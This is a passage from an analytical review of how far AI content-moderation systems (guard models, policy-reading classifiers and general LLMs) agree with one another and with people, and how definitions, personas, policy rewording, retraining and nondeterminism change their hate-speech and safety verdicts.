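| Bluesky's own system | – | 0.3% | 1.00 | 88% | 98% |

(The paper doesn't report accuracy. That column, and the flag shares for instructions, follow from its other figures.)

Accuracy is almost uninformative here, because a system that flagged no posts would also score 98%. The miss rates are more useful but imprecise. They all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so there were apparently only 24 harmful posts, and each one changes a miss rate by about four percentage points.

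Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. On the posts that Bluesky had moderated, agreement was 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 with instructions, and 0.82 between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 with examples. These are different pairs of models, so the higher figure doesn't show that examples make models more consistent.

The coefficients also measure agreement on the chosen label. With eleven possible labels, chance agreement under AC1 is at most 1/11, so an AC1 of 0.78 means that the two models chose the same label for 78% to 80% of the posts. Gemma 4 chose the same label for 82.4% of these posts whether it was given instructions or examples, so changing the form of guidance altered almost as many labels as changing the model. Agreement was higher on random posts, but this is weak evidence that the models flag the same posts. If Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had flagged entirely different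 random posts, their AC1 for flags would still have been about 0.92.

Some of the disagreement is about degree, such as whether an image is "sexual" or "porn". Other cases decide whether a post gets any label at all. For "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie", Gemma 4 chose "threat" and Qwen 3.5 chose "safe". Gemma 4 cited the rule against promoting violence, and Qwen 3.5 cited the protection for provocative political opinion. Both rules are in the policy. (The models cited rules only after deciding, so the citations may not be the real reasons.)

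Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.27). Where one model labeled a text "rude" and the other labeled it "safe", the researchers agreed on the better label in 40% of cases. A more accurate model would not resolve such cases, because the policy doesn't specify which label is correct.

#### Llama 4 and Llama Guard

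Two models from the same family can disagree more than unrelated ones. Majumdar and colleagues compared two Meta models, the guard model Llama Guard 4 and the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Llama 4 Scout flagged 91.7% of the moderated posts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 54.9%, so they disagreed on at least 36.8% of those posts.

Rude posts and nudity account for much of the gap. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults that Llama 4 labelled as rude, and it treated much of the nudity as safe because the images or descriptions weren't explicit. The policy in the prompt covered both, so Llama Guard seems to have partly followed the rules from its training instead. On random posts, the two models flagged similar shares (6.7% for Llama 4 and 7.5% for Llama Guard), but Llama 4 caught 20 of the 24 harmful posts and Llama Guard only 12.

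Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept any policy, flagged 34.2% of random posts, while the general model from the same developer flagged 9.7%. The way the researchers used Shieldstral may have contributed to its higher rate. They asked it about each of ten labels separately and flagged a post if any score reached 0.5, so every harmless post had ten chances to be flagged by mistake.

### Classifiers that ask different questions

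The lowest agreement comes from Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*. They took the prompts of four safety benchmarks, collected answers from five older chatbots, and ran every answer through four classifiers:

- Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, looks for toxicity.
- A classifier from ToxiGen looks for hate speech, including the implicit kind.
- A classifier from HarmBench checks whether the chatbot carried out a harmful request.
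- A classifier from DoNotAnswer checks whether the chatbot refused.

Comparing six pairs of classifiers on four benchmarks gives 24 kappas, of which 22 are below 0.20 and 15 are below 0.05. The other two are 0.384, between the HarmBench and DoNotAnswer classifiers, and 0.331, between Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier on answers to RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective's next highest kappa is 0.119.

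Perspective and the HarmBench classifier can disagree about a text without either being wrong. A politely worded recipe for poison, for example, carries out a harmful request but contains no toxic language. Kappa also can't be high when one classifier flags far more than the other. On average, the HarmBench classifier counted 36% of the chatbots' ordinary answers to HarmBench prompts as harmful. If Perspective flagged 1% of the same answers, kappa could be at most about 0.035, even if the HarmBench classifier had also flagged every one of them.

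Gugg and colleagues suggest that the two highest kappas reflect shared training data or similar architectures. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers in each pair measure nearly the same thing. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has not carried it out, and both Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier detect offensive language. The study gives good reason not to replace Perspective with just any tool sold for "safety", but it doesn't show how well two systems agree when they apply the same rule.

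### Guard models with similar flagging rates

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, compared three guard models that all decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. The texts were 6,920 answers by five chatbots to 346 harmful questions, which each chatbot answered once from memory and three times with different documents to consult. Each guard model applied its own rules. Overall, they flagged similar shares of the answers, but not for every topic:

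| Topic of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing about fraud, probably because its four rules cover only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. It flagged more answers about weapons than WildGuard and Llama Guard did, so the share of all answers it flagged was between theirs. Of the 400 answers to questions about hate speech, WildGuard flagged 100 and Llama Guard flagged 62, so they disagreed on at least 38.

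Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma. Together with the flag shares, these values imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard both flagged about 56% of the answers that at least one of them flagged. For each pair with ShieldGemma, the overlap was about 40%.

The three guard models broadly agreed on which chatbots and conditions produced more harmful answers. A researcher comparing chatbots could therefore reach much the same conclusion with any of them, but a company blocking individual answers would block quite different ones depending on which model it used.

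### Why the coefficients can't be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that the models in the Bluesky study, with an AC1 of about 0.8, agree far better than the guard models, with a kappa of about 0.5. Calculating AC1 for the guard models as well removes most of that difference:

| Pair | Share flagged by each | Reported coefficient | Raw agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, moderated posts | about 93% and 91% | AC1 0.78 | 78–80% (same label) | 0.78 |
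| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 14.1% and 19.6% | kappa 0.66 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | 14.1% and 16.9% | kappa 0.47 or 0.48 | 86% | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma and WildGuard | 16.9% and 19.6% | kappa 0.47 or 0.48 | 84% | 0.78 |

Even the last column isn't a ranking, because the systems were compared under different conditions. To agree, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had to choose the same one of eleven labels, which is harder than agreeing on safe or unsafe. But they were both given the same policy, unlike the guard models.

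Studies also use different thresholds. Gugg and colleagues flagged answers that scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective's toxicity measure, while Chance and Chang, in their study of reclaimed slurs, used Perspective's identity-attack score with a threshold of 0.7. A different threshold would change both which texts are flagged and the kappa.

The choice of texts affects measured agreement just as much, because ordinary posts are mostly easy cases, while previously moderated posts include many hard ones. To compare agreement between pairs of systems, researchers have to run all the systems on the same texts, under the same rules, and use the same statistic. It would also help if every study published the full two-by-two table for each pair, so that readers could calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

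### Models and people on hate speech

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 the same written definition. The models' verdicts on hate speech were not unanimous in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 23.0% for three human annotators. For harassment, the figures were 37.9% and 43.4%.

When three judges split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree. On hate speech, two models therefore disagreed on 9% of conversations on average, and two people on about 15%. On harassment, two models disagreed on 25%, even though all three models were among the strongest of early 2026 and had read the same definition.

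Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used social media comments that many people had rated for an earlier project. They gave nine models the same questionnaire, which asks about insults, dehumanisation, violence and similar features, then asks whether the comment is hate speech. On that last question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among the people. The models' average agreement with the median human rating, measured with a weighted kappa, was 0.700.

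Agreement is much lower on reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang compared nine systems with the majority view of annotators from the communities concerned, and kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system had a negative kappa. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, and WildGuard flagged all of those, so it was right only 37% of the time.

Part of the disagreement comes from a mismatch of tasks. WildGuard judges whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and Chance and Chang had to treat its "yes" as a verdict that the slur was derogatory. But a platform that used WildGuard on posts would have the same problem. The general models' explanations were worded very similarly even when their verdicts differed, so comparing explanations is a poor way to check whether two systems would make the same decisions.

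### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose two systems are each wrong about 10% of posts. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only one right | 18% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are right | 99% | 92% |

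The systems with shared mistakes agree more often, but their agreed verdicts are less reliable. The difference is even greater for a platform that sends only disputed posts to human reviewers. Perfect reviewers would catch only 20% of each system's mistakes when the systems share mistakes, compared with 90% in the other case.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so for accurate models and for those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Similar training data may be one cause. The main analysis used multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose different wrong answers. A yes-or-no flag has only one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong about a post always agree about it.

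For hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol found a shared tendency of this kind. They used a Rasch model, which separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater calls things hateful:

log(*p*_k / *p*_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here *p*_k is the probability that the rater picks answer *k* rather than the next milder or more severe one, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is how hard it is for any comment to get a high rating on that question. τ_k adjusts for the step from one answer to the next. α is the rater's own standard, and a rater with a lower α calls comments hateful more readily.

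All nine models had a lower α than the median person. They also said yes to the overall hate-speech question even more readily than expected from their general standard. If all nine lean the same way, they will agree with one another on many comments that most people would answer differently. This lean may be shrinking, since the more capable models in a larger set of 33 tended to have a higher α.

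*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini matched the human label on 86.4% of samples. The model classified 748 acceptable samples as hateful and 270 hateful samples as acceptable.

Compared with the human ratings, all nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's models were more likely to find hate in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. Running a second or third model as a check would probably not reveal either pattern, because the added models would probably share it.

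The hate-speech study uses different coefficients for the models' agreement with each other and with people, so the gap between 0.861 and 0.700 is only a rough guide. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) used Cohen's kappa for both, although its texts were mathematics tutoring sessions. Three models from different companies classified 100 pupils' mistakes. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 among the models, but 0.524 to 0.597 between the models and the labels that two human raters had agreed on. A majority vote of the models did no better against those labels, at 0.568. RAG-Safety-Bench also uses a majority vote. It counts an answer as unsafe when at least two of its three guard models do, so any mistake that two of them share affects its results.

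These results don't prove that people are right when they disagree with models. Cohn and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of only 0.588 before they discussed their differences. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* attributes many of the disagreements to annotator error. Some annotators had filed a conversation under one related category and ignored the others, although the instructions allowed several. The models judged each category separately, as the rules required. The paper makes a convincing case that the models followed this rule better than people did, but the evidence comes from the researchers' reading of the disputed conversations, not from the models' agreement.

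Disagreement between two systems doesn't prove that either made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on 14 text-classification tasks. The models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts that the coders also disagreed about. It therefore makes sense for a person to review posts on which two good systems disagree, since they may find that the rule doesn't cover them. To measure its error rate, a platform also needs people to check a random sample of the posts on which the systems agree.

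## What changes when the definition, the policy text or the persona changes

A platform can change a model's verdicts by editing only the prompt. If a forum extends its hate speech rule to cover caste, the model should start flagging posts it used to allow. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning should not affect the verdicts, and neither should telling the model that it is a conservative politician. A fair test has to include new rules as well as new wordings, because a model that ignored the policy would also give the same verdicts after a rewording.

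### Seven definitions of hate speech

Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis, gave two small models seven definitions of hate speech, one at a time, in otherwise identical prompts. Some were general definitions, and others drew on Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and the Croatian Criminal Code. The models judged 3,728 sentences from an extended version of HateCheck, the test set that Wang and Song used. These are the error rates for five of the definitions:

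| Definition | Llama 3 8B: false positives | Llama 3 8B: misses | Qwen2.5 7B: false positives | Qwen2.5 7B: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Restrictive | 36% | 7% | 23% | 7% |
| Based on Meta's policy | 39% | 3% | 29% | 4% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 32% | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| Based on Croatian law | 47% | 2% | 21% | 18% |

Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% across the definitions, but its mix of errors changed more than that narrow range suggests. Qwen judged 20.2% of the sentences correctly under some definitions and wrongly under others. The labels never changed, so its verdicts on those sentences depended on the definition. Switching from the Reddit definition to the Croatian one must have changed at least 12% of Qwen's verdicts.

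Some of these changes may have been right. The Croatian definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred. "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about women" is contemptuous, but it arguably incites nobody, so a model that does not flag it could be following the definition correctly. Dragomir did not relabel the sentences for each definition, so the test would still count this as a miss.

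Llama flagged more sentences with the Croatian definition than with the basic one, which is harder to defend because the Croatian definition is narrower. The basic definition covers any abusive or insulting language that explicitly targets a protected group. Given the same Croatian definition, the two models disagreed on at least 19% of the sentences.

Both models also tended to ignore exceptions. The definition based on Meta's policy exempts people who condemn or report hate speech, but under it Llama correctly passed only 16% of the sentences that quote hate in order to reject it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." Its best result with any definition was 34%, and Qwen's was 47%. Qwen got 228 sentences wrong under all seven definitions, and 135 of them were counter-speech. Newer models would probably do better, since the four that Wang and Song tested had a balanced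 accuracy of at least 95% on HateCheck.

### Models built to read a policy

Some developers train models specifically to apply whatever policy a customer writes. One such model is CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), from the American company Zentropi. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training the first version, which has 9 billion parameters, on data in which the same post appears with opposite labels under different policies. For example, a broad hate speech policy might forbid microaggressions, while a narrow one forbids only violent threats against a few groups. The model can't learn a fixed idea of hate speech from such data, so it has to read the policy to predict the label.

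This only works if each policy gives a clear answer, so the team tested its drafts by paraphrasing them:

1. A person writes a policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words, keeping the meaning.
3. A labelling tool that runs on GPT-4 labels the same texts under both versions.
4. People review the texts whose labels differ and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.

The team repeated these steps until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. Even at that level of agreement, the wording can still change some verdicts. If each version flags 100 posts and the F1 is exactly 0.9, they share 90 flagged posts, and each flags 10 that the other passes. The verdict then depends on the wording for 20 of the 110 posts that at least one version flags.

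CoPE had an F1 of 91% on the team's own hate speech test, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Both had 84% on Ethos, a public dataset. CoPE's weakest topic was harassment, at 73%.

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the second version of CoPE, reports a new test from May 2026. On hate speech, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the new CoPE and 0.81 for the old one. Averaged over seven topics, the new CoPE scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, at 0.81 to 0.78. These averages are imprecise because, judging by the published figures, the test appears to have included only 30 violating texts about drugs and 39 about violence.

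CoPE's largest advantage over GPT-5.4 was on toxicity, which Chakrabarti and colleagues define unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation in the 2026 test, but only 41% of its flags were right, compared with 76% for the new CoPE. GPT-5.4 may have applied the everyday meaning of "toxic" instead of the written one. However, the test policies and labels came from Zentropi, and CoPE had trained on policies and labels made in much the same way.

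OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reads the customer's policy, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it to developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model classified 46.3% of texts correctly when applying several policies at once, and the 20b model 43.6%.

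Those figures understate the model's accuracy on each policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If errors were unrelated, 86% accuracy on each of five policies would produce a score of about 47%. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy, so a moderator can't rely on it to explain a verdict.

There is little independent evidence about either model. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper from a rival developer, gave both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard the developer's own safety policy, and they scored more than 10 F1 points below the developer's model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model, came within 0.3 points of the developer's model on users' requests, so specialised training is not always necessary. Zentropi's model had the best average score on Zentropi's policies, and the Iris model also scored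 best on its own developer's policy, so these results don't show which model would follow a newspaper's own rules.

ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools and hosts both CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard in its model community, acknowledges that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, especially for models that read custom policies. The developers' published scores for the two models measure accuracy, not how often paraphrasing the policy would change their verdicts.

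### One statement under two versions of a rule

Karg's *Would it stay up?* uses CoPE to compare the written hate speech rules of nine platforms, in 29 versions dating from 2022 to 2026. Visitors choose a statement and see CoPE's verdict under each version. The verdicts are a model's reading of the rules and don't show what any platform removed.

Under Snapchat's 2022 rule, CoPE's verdict is to remove a test statement that criticises a religion's teaching. Karg lists no removal verdict for the 2024 rule, which implies that the statement would stay up. By contrast, CoPE's verdict on a statement criticising immigration policy is removal under the 2022, 2024 and March 2026 versions.

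Only the rule text differs between the two readings of the religious statement, so the new text must have caused the new verdict. It may simply have made a mistake less likely, so the new verdict doesn't show that Snapchat began to tolerate criticism of religion. Karg wrote both statements as examples of acceptable speech and counts the removals among CoPE's mistakes. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds such as religion, and such a short rule does little to help the model distinguish an attack on believers from an argument about belief.

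CoPE's confidence in these removals reached 79%, so the site's warning label for verdicts below 65% would not appear on all of them. Some platforms can limit a post's reach or label it instead of removing it. Asking about two of these outcomes at once changed CoPE's answers, so Karg had to ask about each one separately.

### Four hundred personas

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested what happens when the prompt gives the model an identity. They used 200,000 personas, which are one-line descriptions of invented people, such as a graduate student who organises protests. Six models each answered a 62-question political test as every persona. For each model, the researchers then picked 400 extreme personas, 100 from each corner of a chart with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (authoritarian to libertarian).

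Three of the models judged 10,000 texts from a hate speech dataset called Hate-Identity, once for each persona. The other three judged 458 memes. On the texts, the personas changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but individual verdicts changed more:

| Model | Kappa, same corner | Kappa, different corners | Texts with any disagreement among 400 personas | Verdicts that differ between two personas, same corner | Verdicts that differ between two personas, different corners |
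|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 41.1% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 48.1% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 42.4% | 5.7% | 7.5% |

(The last two columns follow from the paper's agreement rates on the disputed texts.)

The 41% to 48% figures are easy to misread. A text counts as disputed if even one persona out of 400 dissents, so the share depends heavily on the number of personas. Suppose each persona has a small chance *e* of departing from the usual verdict, independently of the others. The chance that *n* personas are not unanimous is

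1 − (1 − *e*)^*n* − *e*^*n*

With *e* = 0.1%, the share of disputed texts is 0.2% for two personas, 1% for ten, 10% for 100 and 33% for 400. Real personas are not independent, but adding one can never lower the share, because a disputed text stays disputed. For a platform that might swap one persona for another, the relevant figure is the 6% to 8% of verdicts that would change.

The persona's politics accounts for only a small part of the changes in verdicts. Switching to a persona from a different corner of the political compass changed at most 1.8 percentage points more verdicts than switching to another persona from the same corner. Flagging rates did differ between corners, with Llama 3.1 70B flagging 31.5% of the texts when given authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% when given libertarian left-wing ones.

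The persona's politics mattered much more when the texts were about politics. Civelli and colleagues also tested 200 personas from the economic left and 200 from the right on 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement between personas (kappa) was 0.583 within a camp and 0.414 between camps. With left-wing personas, the model flagged 70% of the posts attacking liberals and 63% of those attacking right-wingers; with right-wing personas, it flagged 51% and 76% respectively. Qwen2.5 32B showed a similar bias towards the persona's own side, while the smallest model flagged more posts attacking either side when given a left-wing persona.

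The models were partly following the prompt, which told them to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview" and sensitivity to hateful content. The experiment therefore shows the risk a platform takes when it asks a model to judge as a particular kind of person would. A passing mention of an identity might have a much smaller effect.

Safety training seems to make models harder to sway. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared models with more safety training to "uncensored" ones with little. Political personas influenced the more heavily trained models less, and those models also detected hate speech with a higher strict accuracy (69.0% against 64.1%). Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting safety training alone, because they compared models as deployed, which can differ in other ways.

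All the models were overconfident, and their stated certainty was unreliable, so a platform couldn't reliably use low confidence to identify verdicts that a persona had influenced.

Consistent decisions across personas do not always indicate good judgement. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) tested Gemma 3 4B on political tweets in three languages. The model strongly tended to label them offensive, even when given a persona that downplays offensiveness. In 89% of cases, it gave "offensive" a probability of at least 95% or at most 5%. When a model's probabilities are this extreme, a persona will have little effect on its decisions, but a legitimate change to the rules may also have little effect.

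### The same rule in different words

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) is the most careful test of rewording. Its models judged records of AI agents' actions, not hate speech, but the task was similar in that they read a policy and a text, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

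A model may change its verdict even when it gets exactly the same prompt again, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this rerun noise:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The last column gives the total share of verdicts that changed, without subtracting noise.

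| Model | Rerun noise | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: moved exceptions | Excess: all three | Strict to lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
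| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient rule changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". But the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample, because people label half of the items taken from the main benchmark differently under strict and lenient standards, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark.

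The paper's other main warning, that 18% to 43% of the changes were unreasonable, also needs careful interpretation. A change counted as unreasonable if it occurred on a clear-cut item after a rewrite that preserved the policy's meaning. Three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning, and about half of the items were clear-cut, so about 30% of changes would count as unreasonable even if they were scattered at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, even though rewording the policy changed no more of its verdicts than a rerun did.

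Even on clear-cut items, rewording the policy still changed 2.7% to 6.5% of the smaller models' verdicts beyond rerun noise. Rewording sometimes corrected errors. In one example, the model wrongly judged it unsafe when an agent refused an illegal request, until the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

A policy's format can also affect accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of rules that stop coding agents from leaking data, compared a policy written in prose with the same content in JSON, a structured data format. Accuracy was 96.8% with prose and 90.7% with JSON. With JSON, detection of leaks fell from 96.5% to 92.7% and false positives fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. The two JSON rates alone would give an accuracy of about 96%, so the reported 90.7% probably includes another kind of failure, such as badly formatted answers.

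Majumdar and colleagues provide the closest evidence for real social media posts. They gave models increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy. On random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 96% of Qwen 3.5's stayed the same at every level of detail. Gemma 4's percentage is high largely because it flagged few of these posts, only 3.8% with the full policy. The 5% whose verdict changed must therefore make up more than half of all the posts it flagged at any level. Some of those changes were desirable, since the added detail was meant to clarify the rules.

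A written policy influences a model's verdicts but doesn't fully determine them. When Weng and colleagues' models were given the same policy, pairs of them agreed on 63% to 88% of items, so changing the model altered more verdicts than rewording the policy did. A model's sensitivity to wording also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording of the four smaller models under the first policy and the most affected under a second, so a platform would have to run the test on its own rules.

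## Retrained models, repeated runs and services that change over time

A platform can get a different moderation decision on the same text even if it hasn't changed its policy or prompt. The provider may have retrained or replaced the model, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request.

### One classifier trained 40 times

A provider that retrains a model usually changes several things at once, such as the data and the labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the churn in its decisions comes from deliberate improvements. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) isolated an unintended part of this churn by repeating the last stage of training 40 times for ToxiGen-RoBERTa, the most accurate of eight widely downloaded toxicity classifiers.

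The 40 versions differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Here the seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the model's final layer, neither of which is related to what counts as toxic.

Gomez and colleagues dropped five versions whose accuracy was too far below the original's and kept the 35 that a statistical test could not distinguish from it. They found predictive multiplicity, meaning equally accurate models gave conflicting verdicts on the same text. Across four test datasets, 34.2% of the texts received conflicting verdicts from at least two of the 35 versions. When they repeated the experiment with a second classifier, trained on comments published by Jigsaw, they kept 18 of 20 versions, which conflicted on 23.9% of the texts.

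### Arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement

The 34.2% is what Gomez and colleagues call arbitrariness, the share of texts on which any two versions conflict. It is easy to mistake this for the chance that retraining a model flips a decision. Their other measure, pairwise disagreement, comes much closer to that chance. For each text, it is the share of all possible pairs of versions that conflict, and the reported figure is the average over all texts. If *k* of *M* versions dissent on a text, the share of conflicting pairs is

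2*k*(*M* − *k*) / (*M*(*M* − 1))

With 35 versions, the two measures treat a text as follows:

| Dissenting versions | Arbitrary? | Pairs that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0% |
| 1 | Yes | 5.7% |
| 5 | Yes | 25.2% |
| 17 | Yes | 51.4% |

A single dissenter is enough to make a text fully arbitrary, although any two versions picked at random would still agree on it more than 94% of the time. The results for the two classifiers look much less alarming when measured by pairs:

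| Test dataset | ToxiGen-trained: pairwise | ToxiGen-trained: arbitrary | Jigsaw-trained: pairwise | Jigsaw-trained: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 35.7% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.0% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| All four | 8.4% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

(The paper's text gives 8.3% where its table has 8.4%.)

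Replacing one version with another would therefore change about 8% of a platform's verdicts on texts like these. That is similar to the 6% to 8% that changed when Civelli and colleagues swapped one persona for another. As with their 400 personas, the arbitrary share can only grow as researchers add more versions, so the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% is partly due to comparing 35 versions with 18. The pairwise figures don't have this problem.

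Gomez and colleagues compare the 34% to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, and argue that this violates freedom of expression and due process. The comparison exaggerates the randomness. If the versions had decided those texts by fair coin flips, about half of all pairs would have disagreed on them, and overall pairwise disagreement would have been about 17%. The actual figure is half that, which corresponds to a typical split of about 5 versions against 30 on those texts.

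The seed also accounts for only a minority of the mistakes. Accuracy figures from Gomez and colleagues show that the original classifier was wrong on 16.6% of the ToxiGen texts. When two versions disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one is wrong. Pairwise disagreement is 6.8%, so if two versions are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 3.4% of the texts and both are wrong on 13.2%. About four fifths of one version's errors would therefore remain after retraining with another seed.

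The original classifier was wrong 42% of the time on DynaHate, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. By the same calculation, only about a tenth of those errors depend on the seed, so the errors that persist across seeds are the bigger problem for a platform using such a classifier.

Still, platforms would not see this churn in the statistics they usually watch. If two equally accurate versions conflict on 8.4% of texts, the new one corrects the old one's mistake on 4.2% and makes a new mistake on another 4.2%. The share of conflicting verdicts would probably be much smaller on an ordinary forum, since all four datasets contain many difficult texts and most forum posts are easy to classify.

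#### Texts about different groups

In the paper's most quoted comparison, the versions conflicted on 38% of statements about race but only 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues don't say which classifier these figures describe. Elsewhere they report that the 35 ToxiGen-trained versions conflicted on about 30% of misogynistic or misandrist statements and 35% of anti-LGBTQ ones. The 20% therefore probably comes from the Jigsaw-trained versions, where the difference between groups was much larger.

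Some difference between groups seems real, because anti-LGBTQ statements had the higher share with both classifiers. But the statements about each group are different texts, whereas Wang and Song used identical templates. One group's statements may be harder to classify, or more of them may come from a difficult dataset. Gomez and colleagues suggest that training on ToxiGen, which has about the same number of examples for every group, may have kept the differences small.

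#### Texts that people agreed about

Gomez and colleagues tested whether the versions conflict only on texts that people also dispute. They used four datasets that record each annotator's label, and separated the texts on which all annotators agreed from the rest. The versions conflicted more often on the disputed texts, even though their training data contained only the majority label for each text. But they also conflicted on many texts with unanimous labels.

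A few matching labels don't make a text obvious, so Gomez and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models struggle with statements that would be obvious to any human judge. In ToxiGen, three people rated each sentence. If one reader in five would disagree with the usual label, three random readers would still all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Some of the "unanimous" texts are therefore borderline but had too few annotators to show it. A dataset with 20 or more labels per text would allow a much better test.

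The experiment used small classifiers that predate current guard models, but it shows that a provider can retrain a model on the same data, report the same accuracy and still change decisions. A real update usually changes the data too, which should change more decisions.

### Why identical calls can give different answers

Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable next token, but the probabilities vary slightly from one call to the next.

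The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, it then rounds 100.8 to 101.

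*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such differences can reach a customer's verdict:

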